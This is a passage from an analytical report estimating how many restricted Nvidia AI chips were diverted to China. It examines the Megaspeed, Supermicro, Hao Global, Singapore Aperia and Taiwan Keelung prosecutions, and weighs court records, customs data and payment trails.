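Some evidence points directly to China. In a Mandarin presentation circulated to investors in 2024, Megaspeed described the largest cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner as being "in a specific area". MEXC's summary also describes a Chinese company that used the same branding as Megaspeed, claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia and advertised jobs near a Shanghai site for people to work on restricted Nvidia chips.

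In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that restricted chips had passed through the supply chain to a Shanghai data center linked to Huang Le. Its reporters traced one GB300 rack there to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). Gigabyte is looking into the matter (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China*).

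The rack is good evidence that at least some of this equipment reached China, but it is little help in estimating how much, because the model holds 72 chips, or about 180 H100e, and the gap is 50,000 chips. A link to Megaspeed's founder also does not prove that Megaspeed imported the rack. Investigators could check whether it did by comparing the rack's serial number with the records of the November 2025 shipment, which consisted of the same product.

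### The December 2026 indictment

The new charges are in a superseding indictment, which replaces the March indictment in the Supermicro case. It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors describe both Shao and Chang as fugitives. Shao faces the same three conspiracy charges as the other two, with a combined maximum sentence of 30 years.

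Prosecutors allege that Shao coordinated shipments of Nvidia chips to China and used his own companies as a front to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. In the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the U.S. attorney in Manhattan said that Megaspeed's customers included some "with ties to the Chinese military". Scribner reports that one was a conglomerate with such ties. This does not establish that the military used the servers, since a large conglomerate can have many kinds of business.

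Shao also allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed. If true, this would partly explain how a company with so little cash could obtain so much hardware, but it would not explain who paid for the $4.6 billion of imports in the customs records.

Megaspeed is not a defendant. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), calls the indictment the administration's most definitive allegation against the company so far. The allegation is unproven, and because Shao is at large, a jury may not hear the case against him for years, but Liaw's trial could test parts of it sooner.

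The indictment does not appear to add more chips to the Supermicro case. *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) puts the servers' value at about $2.5 billion for Megaspeed and other customers combined, the same total as in March. Neither Faisal nor Scribner gives a separate figure for Megaspeed.

The charges also don't explain the 50,000 missing chips. Servers that Shao ordered through front companies would not normally appear in customs records as Megaspeed's imports, so they would not account for the gap. If prosecutors are right, people working for Megaspeed were willing and able to send restricted servers to China. That is a reason to take more seriously the possibility that the missing chips were smuggled there, but it doesn't show how many were.

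### Is Megaspeed Company-1?

Prosecutors in the Supermicro case did not name Company-1, the pass-through buyer. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cited sources who identified it as a Bangkok company at the center of Thailand's national AI effort. Reuters' *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) names the company as OBON Corp, but Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report.

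Epoch AI had reached the same view in late April by comparing suppliers. Company-1 bought from Supermicro, while Megaspeed bought from Aivres and Nvidia. The December indictment weakens this argument because it alleges that Megaspeed also obtained Supermicro servers, through other people. But it also supports the conclusion, because the alleged purpose of the front companies was to keep Megaspeed's name off the orders, which would hardly have been possible if Megaspeed was the official buyer.

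Company-1 therefore seems to have been the buyer on paper, and Megaspeed one of the parties behind the orders, in the same alleged scheme. If any Supermicro servers passed through Megaspeed's own sites, some chips may appear in both of Epoch AI's largest entries.

Bloomberg's sources also named Alibaba as one of the final customers of the Supermicro servers. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business ties with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and that it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Its known rental of Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia does not contradict that denial.

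### Inquiries that could produce a better count

The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring raised concerns, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the spring of 2025, so American officials were already examining the company when the chips arrived. They may have collected delivery records then, which would be much better evidence than a reconstruction from customs data.

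Malaysia may be able to contribute the most to explaining the gap. Its trade ministry said in 2025 that it saw no clear evidence of violations. By November 2026 the authorities were investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported the AI hardware it imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Export declarations could show that chips left lawfully for another country, but the absence of a declaration would not prove that the chips stayed, because a smuggler might use a false description.

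Singapore police detained Huang Le for questioning and later released her, and said they were examining possible breaches of local law. They are well placed to obtain company accounts and bank records, which could show who paid for the chips and whether Megaspeed resold any, but not where the hardware is.

Nvidia holds the missing warehouse figures. Its board has opened an independent investigation, and members of Congress are questioning the company about its export compliance. Either could obtain the full inventory and the date of each visit, which would show whether the November batch explains part of the gap. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during the controversy, and the company later reinstated him. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* says the reinstatement increased scrutiny from Congress. The Justice Department has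 said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

Megaspeed has announced its own audit to account for all its restricted chips. The audit would prove little if the company chose the sites and supplied the lists, since Liaw and Chang allegedly exploited those same weaknesses at Supermicro. An outside auditor with Nvidia's serial numbers and the customs records could account for the chips much more reliably.

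Any new count will also have to start over, because Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant and even the chips Nvidia found may have moved since.

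## Operation Gatekeeper and the smaller American prosecutions

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Three of the smaller American traders on the list, Hao Global, Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions, together account for about 3,500 H100e, or just over 1% of the total.

Their cases still matter because one of them has unusually good records. Hao Global, a Houston company at the center of what prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, is the only case for which Epoch AI takes its chip count from a plea agreement. Court papers also show much of what the company's owner ordered, what he paid and where agents stopped a shipment. They help explain why the count is only 1,776 chips when the headline figure is $160 million.

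### Hao Global's purchases

Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Department of Justice made the pleas public on 8 December in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in South Texas.

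The Wire China, a news magazine about Chinese business, reconstructed the purchases from court documents. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Two Chinese companies paid him through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan.

Hsu's first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards at a total of $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs, so the order held up to 480 chips, at $22,500 each if every board was full. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that an American company would use them, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. In November he inspected the chips in North Carolina and then described them on the shipping papers as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling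 AI chips to China*. The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong.

Lenovo calls this "a standard U.S. domestic sale" and says the customer falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Because the declared user was American, Lenovo would have recorded these chips as being in the United States. An analyst who looked for missing chips only among sales to Southeast Asia would not have found them.

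Hsu's next customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired him $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s in total. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user.

BIS agents stopped the first batch in Atlanta on 24 February. Covering Katy reports that it contained 32 chips, while The Wire China reports 32 baseboards, which could hold 256 chips. The larger figure is more likely, because Hsu had ordered whole baseboards and CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* describes the detained goods as baseboards.

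### The relabelled chips and the ransom

After Atlanta, Hsu turned to a network of Chinese-run warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue "Tom" Gong, whose company provided IT services to internet cafes and karaoke businesses, directed workers there through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. The workers covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", a made-up brand. Investigators found five shipments relabeled this way. Prosecutors say the exporters declared the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, probably on their way to China.

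An inspector who relies on labels can miss Nvidia hardware or wrongly believe it is present. Gong's workers allegedly mislabeled Nvidia chips so that customs officers would not recognize them. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly put real labels on fake servers to satisfy inspectors who expected to find Nvidia hardware.

In early May 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent in an undercover agent, who saw workers changing the labels. One worker said that Gong gave instructions through the group chat and that workers were paid in cash. Agents then quietly removed all the GPUs, and the smugglers apparently believed thieves had taken them.

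On 20 May someone affiliated with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to get the chips back, on condition that a team could inspect them first. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan organised the team. He was co-chief executive of Asiacom Americas, the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese data center company. On 27 May the team opened the boxes in a government warehouse, in view of surveillance cameras, and compared the contents with photographs showing the Nvidia labels. An affiliate then wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. When the smugglers came back with three trucks, agents detained the goods.

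The buyers' inspection was more thorough than a count of boxes. They had money at stake and wanted to know what was inside.

Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate the 2018 export control act and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country. Both pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston when The Wire China published its account in March 2026. Hsu's plea does not establish what either of them did or knew.

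Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and the court had set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. The Wire China's account, published after that date, mentions his plea but no sentence.

### How $160 million became 1,776 chips

The $160 million covered more than 7,000 chips, according to court papers, so the average price was about $23,000. The 1,776 chips believed to have reached China were about a quarter of the total and would have cost roughly $41 million at Lenovo's prices.

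Seizures don't fully explain the rest. The Justice Department announced that it had seized more than $50 million, but subtracting $50 million from $160 million would leave $110 million of chips, or about 4,800, nearly three times the number in the plea.

The $160 million and the $50 million cover different goods. The first relates to Hsu's orders, while the second relates to seizures from the whole operation, and two of the consignments bound for the New Jersey warehouse came from a different vendor, in Massachusetts. The $50 million also includes cash. The department's headline describes it as "Advanced GPUs", but the text below refers to "Nvidia technologies and cash".

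The payments are a better guide to how many chips Hsu bought. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million from China. At Lenovo's prices that would buy about 2,200 chips, or fewer if Hsu kept a margin. The 1,776 chips that got through and the 256 or so detained in Atlanta come to about 2,030. The match is rough and may be partly luck, since Hsu could also have used other money. But it suggests that most of the missing 5,000 chips were neither smuggled nor seized. Hsu had agreed to buy them but probably never paid.

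Reports of the case can obscure this distinction. The Justice Department wrote that the GPUs "were ultimately shipped to the PRC, Hong Kong and other destinations", which a reader could take to mean all of them. CyberScoop wrote in one paragraph that Hao Global had sold $160 million of chips to Chinese businesses, and in the next that Hsu and others had exported or attempted to export them.

The figure of 1,776 chips is what the parties to a negotiated agreement believed, and nobody counted the chips in China. The first Lenovo order accounts for at most 480 of them, so about 1,300 must have gone in other shipments, perhaps through Canada. The figure also appears to cover only Hsu's chips. If Gong's warehouses relabelled and shipped chips for other vendors too, the whole network delivered more than 1,776.

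The unknown mix of H100s and H200s doesn't matter here, because both count as one H100e.

### Four other cases

None of the other four cases has a comparable record. The announcements describe charges, and the amount of detail varies a lot.

Prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning "Mathew" Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham "Tony" Li and Jing "Harry" Chen, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Ho and Li owned the front company, Janford Realtor, and Raymond allegedly supplied GPUs through his electronics business in Alabama. Two of the four exports in the indictment went through, and law enforcement stopped the other two.

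In California, prosecutors accused Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of exporting GPUs through their company, ALX Solutions. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the company made at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

In another case, in Georgia, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy 750 servers in the name of a company in Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. English paid more than $20 million of the $170 million price, but the sale fell through during compliance reviews. A second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

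In the largest and most recent of the four cases, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) gives further details of the indictment.

| Case | Route | Dates | Value | Chips | Said to have reached China | Legal status when announced |
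|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Malaysia and Thailand | Sept 2023 to Nov 2025 | $3.89 million in payments | 400 A100s, 50 H200s, ten supercomputers with H100s | 400 A100s | Four people indicted, Nov 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | Singapore and Malaysia | Oct 2022 to July 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | About 1,600 (Epoch AI) | About 1,600 (Epoch AI); no official count | Two people charged by complaint, Aug 2025 |
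| $170 million order | Thailand | May 2023 to April 2024 | $170 million | 600 servers with controlled chips | None | Three people charged by complaint, March 2026 |
| EarthMade Computer | Malaysia and Singapore | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million | No official count | Servers worth more than $300 million | One person indicted, Sept 2026 |

The dollar values are a poor guide to how many chips arrived. The $170 million order is the second largest in the table, but it delivered nothing. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the would-be buyers "did not receive GPUs from us". If the sale had gone through, the 600 eight-chip servers would have held 4,800 controlled chips, more than the Hao Global, Janford and ALX deliveries combined.

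In the Janford case, the two shipments that agents stopped probably held about as much computing power as the two that got through. The 400 A100s that got through amount to 126 H100e. The stopped shipments held 50 H200s, which count as 50 H100e, and ten supercomputers, which would add 80 if each held eight H100s. SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025) reproduced a social media post that described the supercomputers as smuggled to China, although agents had stopped them.

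The figure for ALX is less certain because prosecutors gave a value in the "tens of millions of dollars" and no number of chips. Epoch AI's figure of 1,600 chips would fit a value of $40 million at $25,000 per chip, but other values are just as compatible with the charge. The number of shipments, 21, doesn't narrow the range much, since prosecutors specifically describe the contents of only one, from December 2024.

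The EarthMade case could change estimates of smuggled computing power the most. Kovar reports that Lui ordered 27 restricted servers in one transaction for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each server held eight. That would make EarthMade the fourth-largest entry in Epoch AI's April 2026 list, which doesn't include it.

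The estimate depends on a single invoice and an allegation that Lui has not yet answered in court. EarthMade's known receipts, $176 million between January and October 2024, would pay for about 5,000 chips at the same price. They don't include 2023, when the alleged scheme began, so they neither confirm nor contradict the larger number.

An FBI official also said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". The department's summary of the charges mentions only smuggling servers to China, so the official's description of the buyer needs more support.

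The headline values for Hao Global, the failed order and EarthMade total $630 million. A guilty plea is evidence that about $41 million worth was delivered.

### Small companies and their customers' money

The companies in these cases had little that a real AI business would need. Janford Realtor never took part in a real estate deal, and prosecutors don't describe it as running a data center. Geng and Yang founded ALX shortly after the first chip controls. The Wire China describes Hao Global as a shell company.

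Such a company costs little to create. American states typically charge a few hundred dollars or less to register a limited liability company. The chips cost millions, but a trader who finds buyers first and uses their money to pay for the order needs neither a stock of chips nor much capital. Hsu's deposit on the $55.6 million order equalled the sum that Fortune Global had wired him two days earlier. In the Florida case, the defendants allegedly found buyers in China before placing the orders, according to Fortune (2025).

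The profits can be large. In a draft message to possible partners, Kelly wrote of "millions of dollars in profits per order" and invited them to act as a "pass through partner" for customers in China. Zheng told him to remove every mention of China. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that quite a lot of people smuggle opportunistically. Some may have a legitimate trading company and discover that reselling GPUs pays much better.

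Persuading a seller is harder than registering a company. In the Georgia case, Kelly warned English that the supplier wanted details of his company's customers and revenue, and noted that an established competitor had a good website and quarterly earnings reports. English replied that he had faked his own weeks earlier. The supplier later found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied on emails about the order, and the chip maker could not verify the end user.

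Hsu satisfied Lenovo with false assurances, at least for his first order. He may have succeeded because he claimed an American end user, which gave Lenovo less reason to ask about exports, because $10.8 million is much less than $170 million, or because the review was weaker. Grunewald asks whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. Lenovo says it has a rigorous compliance program and cooperated fully with the authorities.

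Traders of this size are unlikely to supply a leading AI company by themselves. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that such schemes probably could not fill a cluster of 100,000 chips or more. He said the chips might instead go to research institutions or military users who run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes the suggestion of military use, saying China has more than enough domestic chips for that purpose. None of the five cases has publicly established who runs the chips now.

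### The payment trail

Payments are often easier to trace than hardware. ALX's declared customers in Singapore and Malaysia paid it nothing. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid it instead, including a Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. Janford's $3.89 million also came from China, and SFist reports that two companies registered in Hong Kong sent the money.

Larger operations seem to have hidden the source of their money better. Hsu's customers sent money through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, so a seller or bank that checked only the last transfer might not have seen a link to China. EarthMade's $176 million came from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies would not normally buy so many servers for themselves, so these two were probably passing on someone else's money.

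Payments can therefore expose a false customer, and they give a better estimate than orders do of how many chips a trader could have bought. They are weaker evidence of where the chips went, because a Hong Kong company could pay for servers that stay in a Malaysian data center.

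## The Singapore and Taiwan prosecutions and the route through Malaysia

Police in Singapore know which companies bought a large number of AI servers and that the servers went on to Malaysia, but they have not said where the servers went after that.

The investigation began with an anonymous tip and became public in late February 2025, when police raided several premises and charged three men. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie were executives of Aperia, a Singaporean technology group. Li Ming, a Chinese citizen, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025), the minister said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers and that they might contain Nvidia chips. He did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination, because "we have no visibility beyond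 our borders".

### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Sending an Nvidia server abroad in breach of American law is therefore not in itself a crime in Singapore, but lying to a supplier to obtain the server carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

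The alleged lies concern the end user. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would use the servers itself. Li allegedly told Supermicro twice in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies.

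Prosecutors can prove such a lie without tracing any servers. If Aperia promised to use a machine itself while planning to sell it, the promise was false even if the buyer ran the machine in Malaysia. A conviction would show that the declared end user was false, but not that any chips reached China.

In March 2025 Shanmugam also said that companies may have committed a second offence by giving Singapore's own agencies a false final destination, on customs papers among other documents. That charge would have required evidence of where the servers really went. The charges police have described since then mostly concern statements to suppliers, possibly because the evidence about the destination is in other countries.

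### Waiting for records from abroad

Singapore asked the United States and Malaysia for help. In 2025 the court adjourned the case until late August, partly so police could seek replies from overseas, according to The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complains of "limited cooperation" from Supermicro in its November 2026 statement, which mainly concerns the related investigation of Megaspeed. Singaporean officials raised the matter with US authorities in July 2025 and repeated their request several times from September, but still received little.

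Malaysia's role is less clear. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia where the servers went. In November 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States about chips that Megaspeed might have moved through the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Both statements could be true if Singapore asked informally, or asked only about Aperia and Li.

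Press coverage often links the case to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose model caused alarm in Washington in January 2025. Shanmugam said the investigation was independent of the American inquiry into DeepSeek's chips. Asked whether any of the servers had reached China or DeepSeek, he said only that they had gone to Malaysia and that there was some basis to assume they had gone further.

### The charges by late 2026

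Prosecutors have widened the case, charging Lim in April 2026 and four companies in July: three from the Aperia group, and Luxuriate Your Life. Wei now faces 11 charges. According to Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, his lawyers say that he and the Aperia companies will contest all the charges, and they have asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. This suggests that the defense may argue that the export rules were changing too fast for traders to follow. That argument would work better against a charge of breaking those rules than against a charge of lying about who would use a server.

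On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Shi's 41 charges allege that the servers were proceeds of fraud by Aperia. If the sales took place, they are good evidence that Aperia was not the servers' end user.

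That makes five people and six companies. Reports of the November charges mention no guilty plea or verdict.

### Checking Epoch AI's two entries

Epoch AI lists about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million for Aperia and about 5,600 worth $140 million for Li. The two entries make up 5.5% of the compute in its list.

The dollar amounts match what prosecutors told the court at a bail hearing on 13 March 2025. They said the total was believed to be around $250 million in Wei's and Woon's cases and $140 million in Li's (Devaraj, 2025, *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*). But the hearing was two weeks after the arrests, and investigators were still working out the scale of the alleged offences.

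The chip counts are much less certain. They were calculated by dividing the money by $25,000 per H100. In the account of the hearing, Devaraj does not say which chips the servers held or how many went to China.

The November charges provide a test of the first assumption. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) reports that the 917 servers cost more than $100 million, which is at least $109,000 each. The chips alone in an eight-chip H100 server would cost about $200,000, so the chips for 917 servers would cost about $183 million. "More than $100 million" could mean $183 million, but it would be an odd way to describe a sum that large.

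If the true total is close to $100 million, many of the servers probably held older chips, or fewer than eight chips each. With eight H100s in each, the 917 servers would provide about 7,300 H100e, but with eight A100s they would provide only about 2,300.

Even if Epoch AI is right about the chips, nobody has shown in court that they reached China. Its entry for Li has the same weakness. The H100 is still a reasonable guess for the chips in the servers he allegedly sought in November 2023, before Nvidia announced Blackwell.

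Wei allegedly spent more than S$38 million (about US$28 million) of the proceeds on a house, which gives some idea of the profits. That amount is about 11% of the Aperia total.

### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Nvidia's accounts had already drawn attention to Singapore. Customers there accounted for 22% of its billings in one quarter, second only to those in the United States (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). Nvidia has explained that it ships most of those goods elsewhere. Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told Singapore's parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. If both percentages applied to the same period, less than 5% of the sum billed to Singapore was for goods delivered there.

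That answers the suspicion that a fifth of Nvidia's output was disappearing into Singapore, but it doesn't show that diversion through Singapore was small. Quarterly Singapore billings rose 80% to $10.1 billion in 2025, so they were about $5.6 billion a year earlier. If Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue was also about 22% then, 1% of that revenue was roughly $250 million a quarter. The $390 million in the Aperia and Li cases averages $78 million a quarter over the 15 months of alleged lies. A flow three times as large could still have been below 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

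The servers may not be counted in either percentage. Aperia and Li allegedly dealt with server makers, so Nvidia's accounts would normally record a sale of chips to Dell or Supermicro, and only the server maker's accounts would show a buyer in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that the servers in its investigation passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market", so a figure for products delivered to Singapore could reasonably leave them out.

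### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to send high-performance chips of US origin out of the country, even if they are only passing through. The false statements alleged in the Aperia case ended in February 2025, before the permit rule began, so permit records are unlikely to show where most of the servers in that case went.

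Malaysian customs officers have seized servers at least twice in the free trade zone of the country's main airport. They took 72 in June 2026 and another 30 on 15 October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The 30 servers were being shipped without a permit between two Asian countries, which officials did not name, and had been declared as electric components. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations and called in a Malaysian company to assist the investigation.

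If each of the 102 servers held eight chips, the two seizures would total 816 chips. The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, or $51,000 per chip, which suggests a Blackwell model. If all the servers held Blackwell chips, the total would be about 2,100 H100e. The seizures are small compared with the 15,600 chips that Epoch AI attributes to Aperia and Li, but they show that chips were still moving through Malaysia illegally a year after the rule began.

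The rule applies only when chips leave Malaysia. Malaysian data centers need not disclose their end users, and Teoh reports that people in the industry estimate about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about customers and limits their Chinese business to 49%. Because renting chips to Chinese companies was generally lawful, no one could tell from the number of imports alone which companies planned to send chips on to China.

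Malaysia's government has become more worried since the Megaspeed affair. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 10 November 2026 that there was no credible evidence against Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any imported chips had been re-exported. A deputy minister then told parliament about a wider review of chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

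On 1 December Johari asked Washington for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's advanced chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the American rules without knowing who the importers were, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

This is surprising, because Bloomberg's reporters had used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to count Megaspeed's imports. Malaysia's customs department must hold at least as much information as a private data company can buy. But the importer named on a declaration may be a logistics company or a data center operator, and the trade ministry may not have matched those names to the tenants who own the chips. An American list would help only if the sellers knew who their real customers were, and Aperia allegedly hid this from its suppliers.

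### The Keelung case

Taiwan's prosecutors have described the hardware in much more detail. On 24 August 2026, the prosecutors' office in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. (The headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the number as eight.) The defendants include two former Supermicro employees and an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang, who is not the Chang from Supermicro's Taiwan office who is a fugitive in the American case. The case is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

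Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The other 56 stayed in Taiwan.

| | Servers | Chips, at eight per server | H100e, if a B300 counts as much as a B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached China | 74 | 592 | about 1,500 |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 | 448 | about 1,130 |
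| Total | 130 | 1,040 | about 2,630 |

The price supports the assumption of eight chips per server. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 56 servers were worth over $15 million, or about $268,000 per server and $33,500 per chip.

The case also shows how an insider can weaken a company's checks. Prosecutors call Chang the "key figure" who authorized the release of the B300s, and Mills reports that the defendants allegedly staged a fake data center audit. Prosecutors also describe a rule that staff must visit any customer who buys more than eight high-end servers. The batch that went through Japan contained exactly eight. If it was a single order, the rule would not have required a visit, though the number may be a coincidence.

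### What customs data can and cannot show

The Keelung routes give a rough test of how well trade statistics capture smuggling. If the exporters declared only the first stop, Taiwan's export data would show 50 of the 74 smuggled servers going to Indonesia and eight to Japan. At most 16, or 22%, would appear as exports to China.

Adding the transit countries' data would help only if the exporters there declared the goods honestly. A search for servers would have missed all 30 that Malaysia seized in October, because they were listed as electric components in the shipping papers. The shipment was also worth just RM50 million, or 0.02% of the RM233 billion that The News International gives for Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States. Even the full $390 million in the Singapore case is about RM1.6 billion, or 0.7% of that figure. Ordinary changes in prices or orders could easily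 hide a flow of that size.

Singapore's data can show that servers left for Malaysia, which police already know. They can't reliably show where the servers ended up, because the companies under investigation supplied any final destination listed in the papers.

Customs data are more useful when they identify the company and describe the goods. With such records, like those behind Bloomberg's count for Megaspeed, an inspector could ask a company to show the chips it had imported. National totals can't be checked this way because they don't identify who should have the hardware.

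### What each country's law lets a prosecutor establish

The three legal systems treat similar conduct differently. According to Mills, breaking American export controls is not in itself a crime under Taiwanese law, so prosecutors relied on breach of trust. This offence broadly means betraying the interests of someone whose affairs one manages, such as an employer. ABC News describes the conduct as illegal exporting and does not name the offence, so the legal basis is less well reported than the number of servers.

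| | Singapore | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main charge | Fraud by false representation | Breach of trust, according to Mills | Conspiracy to break export controls |
| Central question | Did the buyer lie to the supplier about the end user? | Did employees betray their company's interests? | Did the defendants agree to export chips without a required licence? |
| Is a Chinese destination part of the offence? | No | No | Yes, in the China cases |
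| Maximum sentence | 20 years | Five years | 20 years |
| Hardware figures so far | About $390 million in total; 917 servers resold | 130 servers, 74 of them delivered to China | In the Supermicro case, at least $510 million of servers delivered to China |

American law comes closest to addressing what chips China has, because whether a sale was illegal depends partly on where the chips were going. But an American jury can convict people of conspiracy even if no chips reached China, and it does not have to decide how many did.

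The Taiwanese charge has the least to do with China, but the case produced the best count of servers, broken down by route. Prosecutors had an advantage because the servers started out in Taiwan and 56 of them were still there. They also had help from the seller, Supermicro, which says its cooperation led to the arrests of its two former employees. Singapore, by contrast, was still waiting for Supermicro's records more than a year after first asking Washington to intervene.

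## Chips made in Taiwan for Huawei through Sophgo

US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, since September 2020. Yet TSMC's factories in Taiwan appear to have produced two to three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI processors. TSMC's recorded customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company.

The Sophgo case involved controls on manufacturing, while in the other cases someone allegedly sent finished Nvidia chips to a prohibited destination. Huawei could design a good AI chip but had trouble finding anyone to make it in large numbers.

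No court has tested this account. It rests on physical analysis of Huawei's products, BIS's decision to blacklist Sophgo, and reports that mostly cite anonymous officials and industry sources.

### Dies and processors

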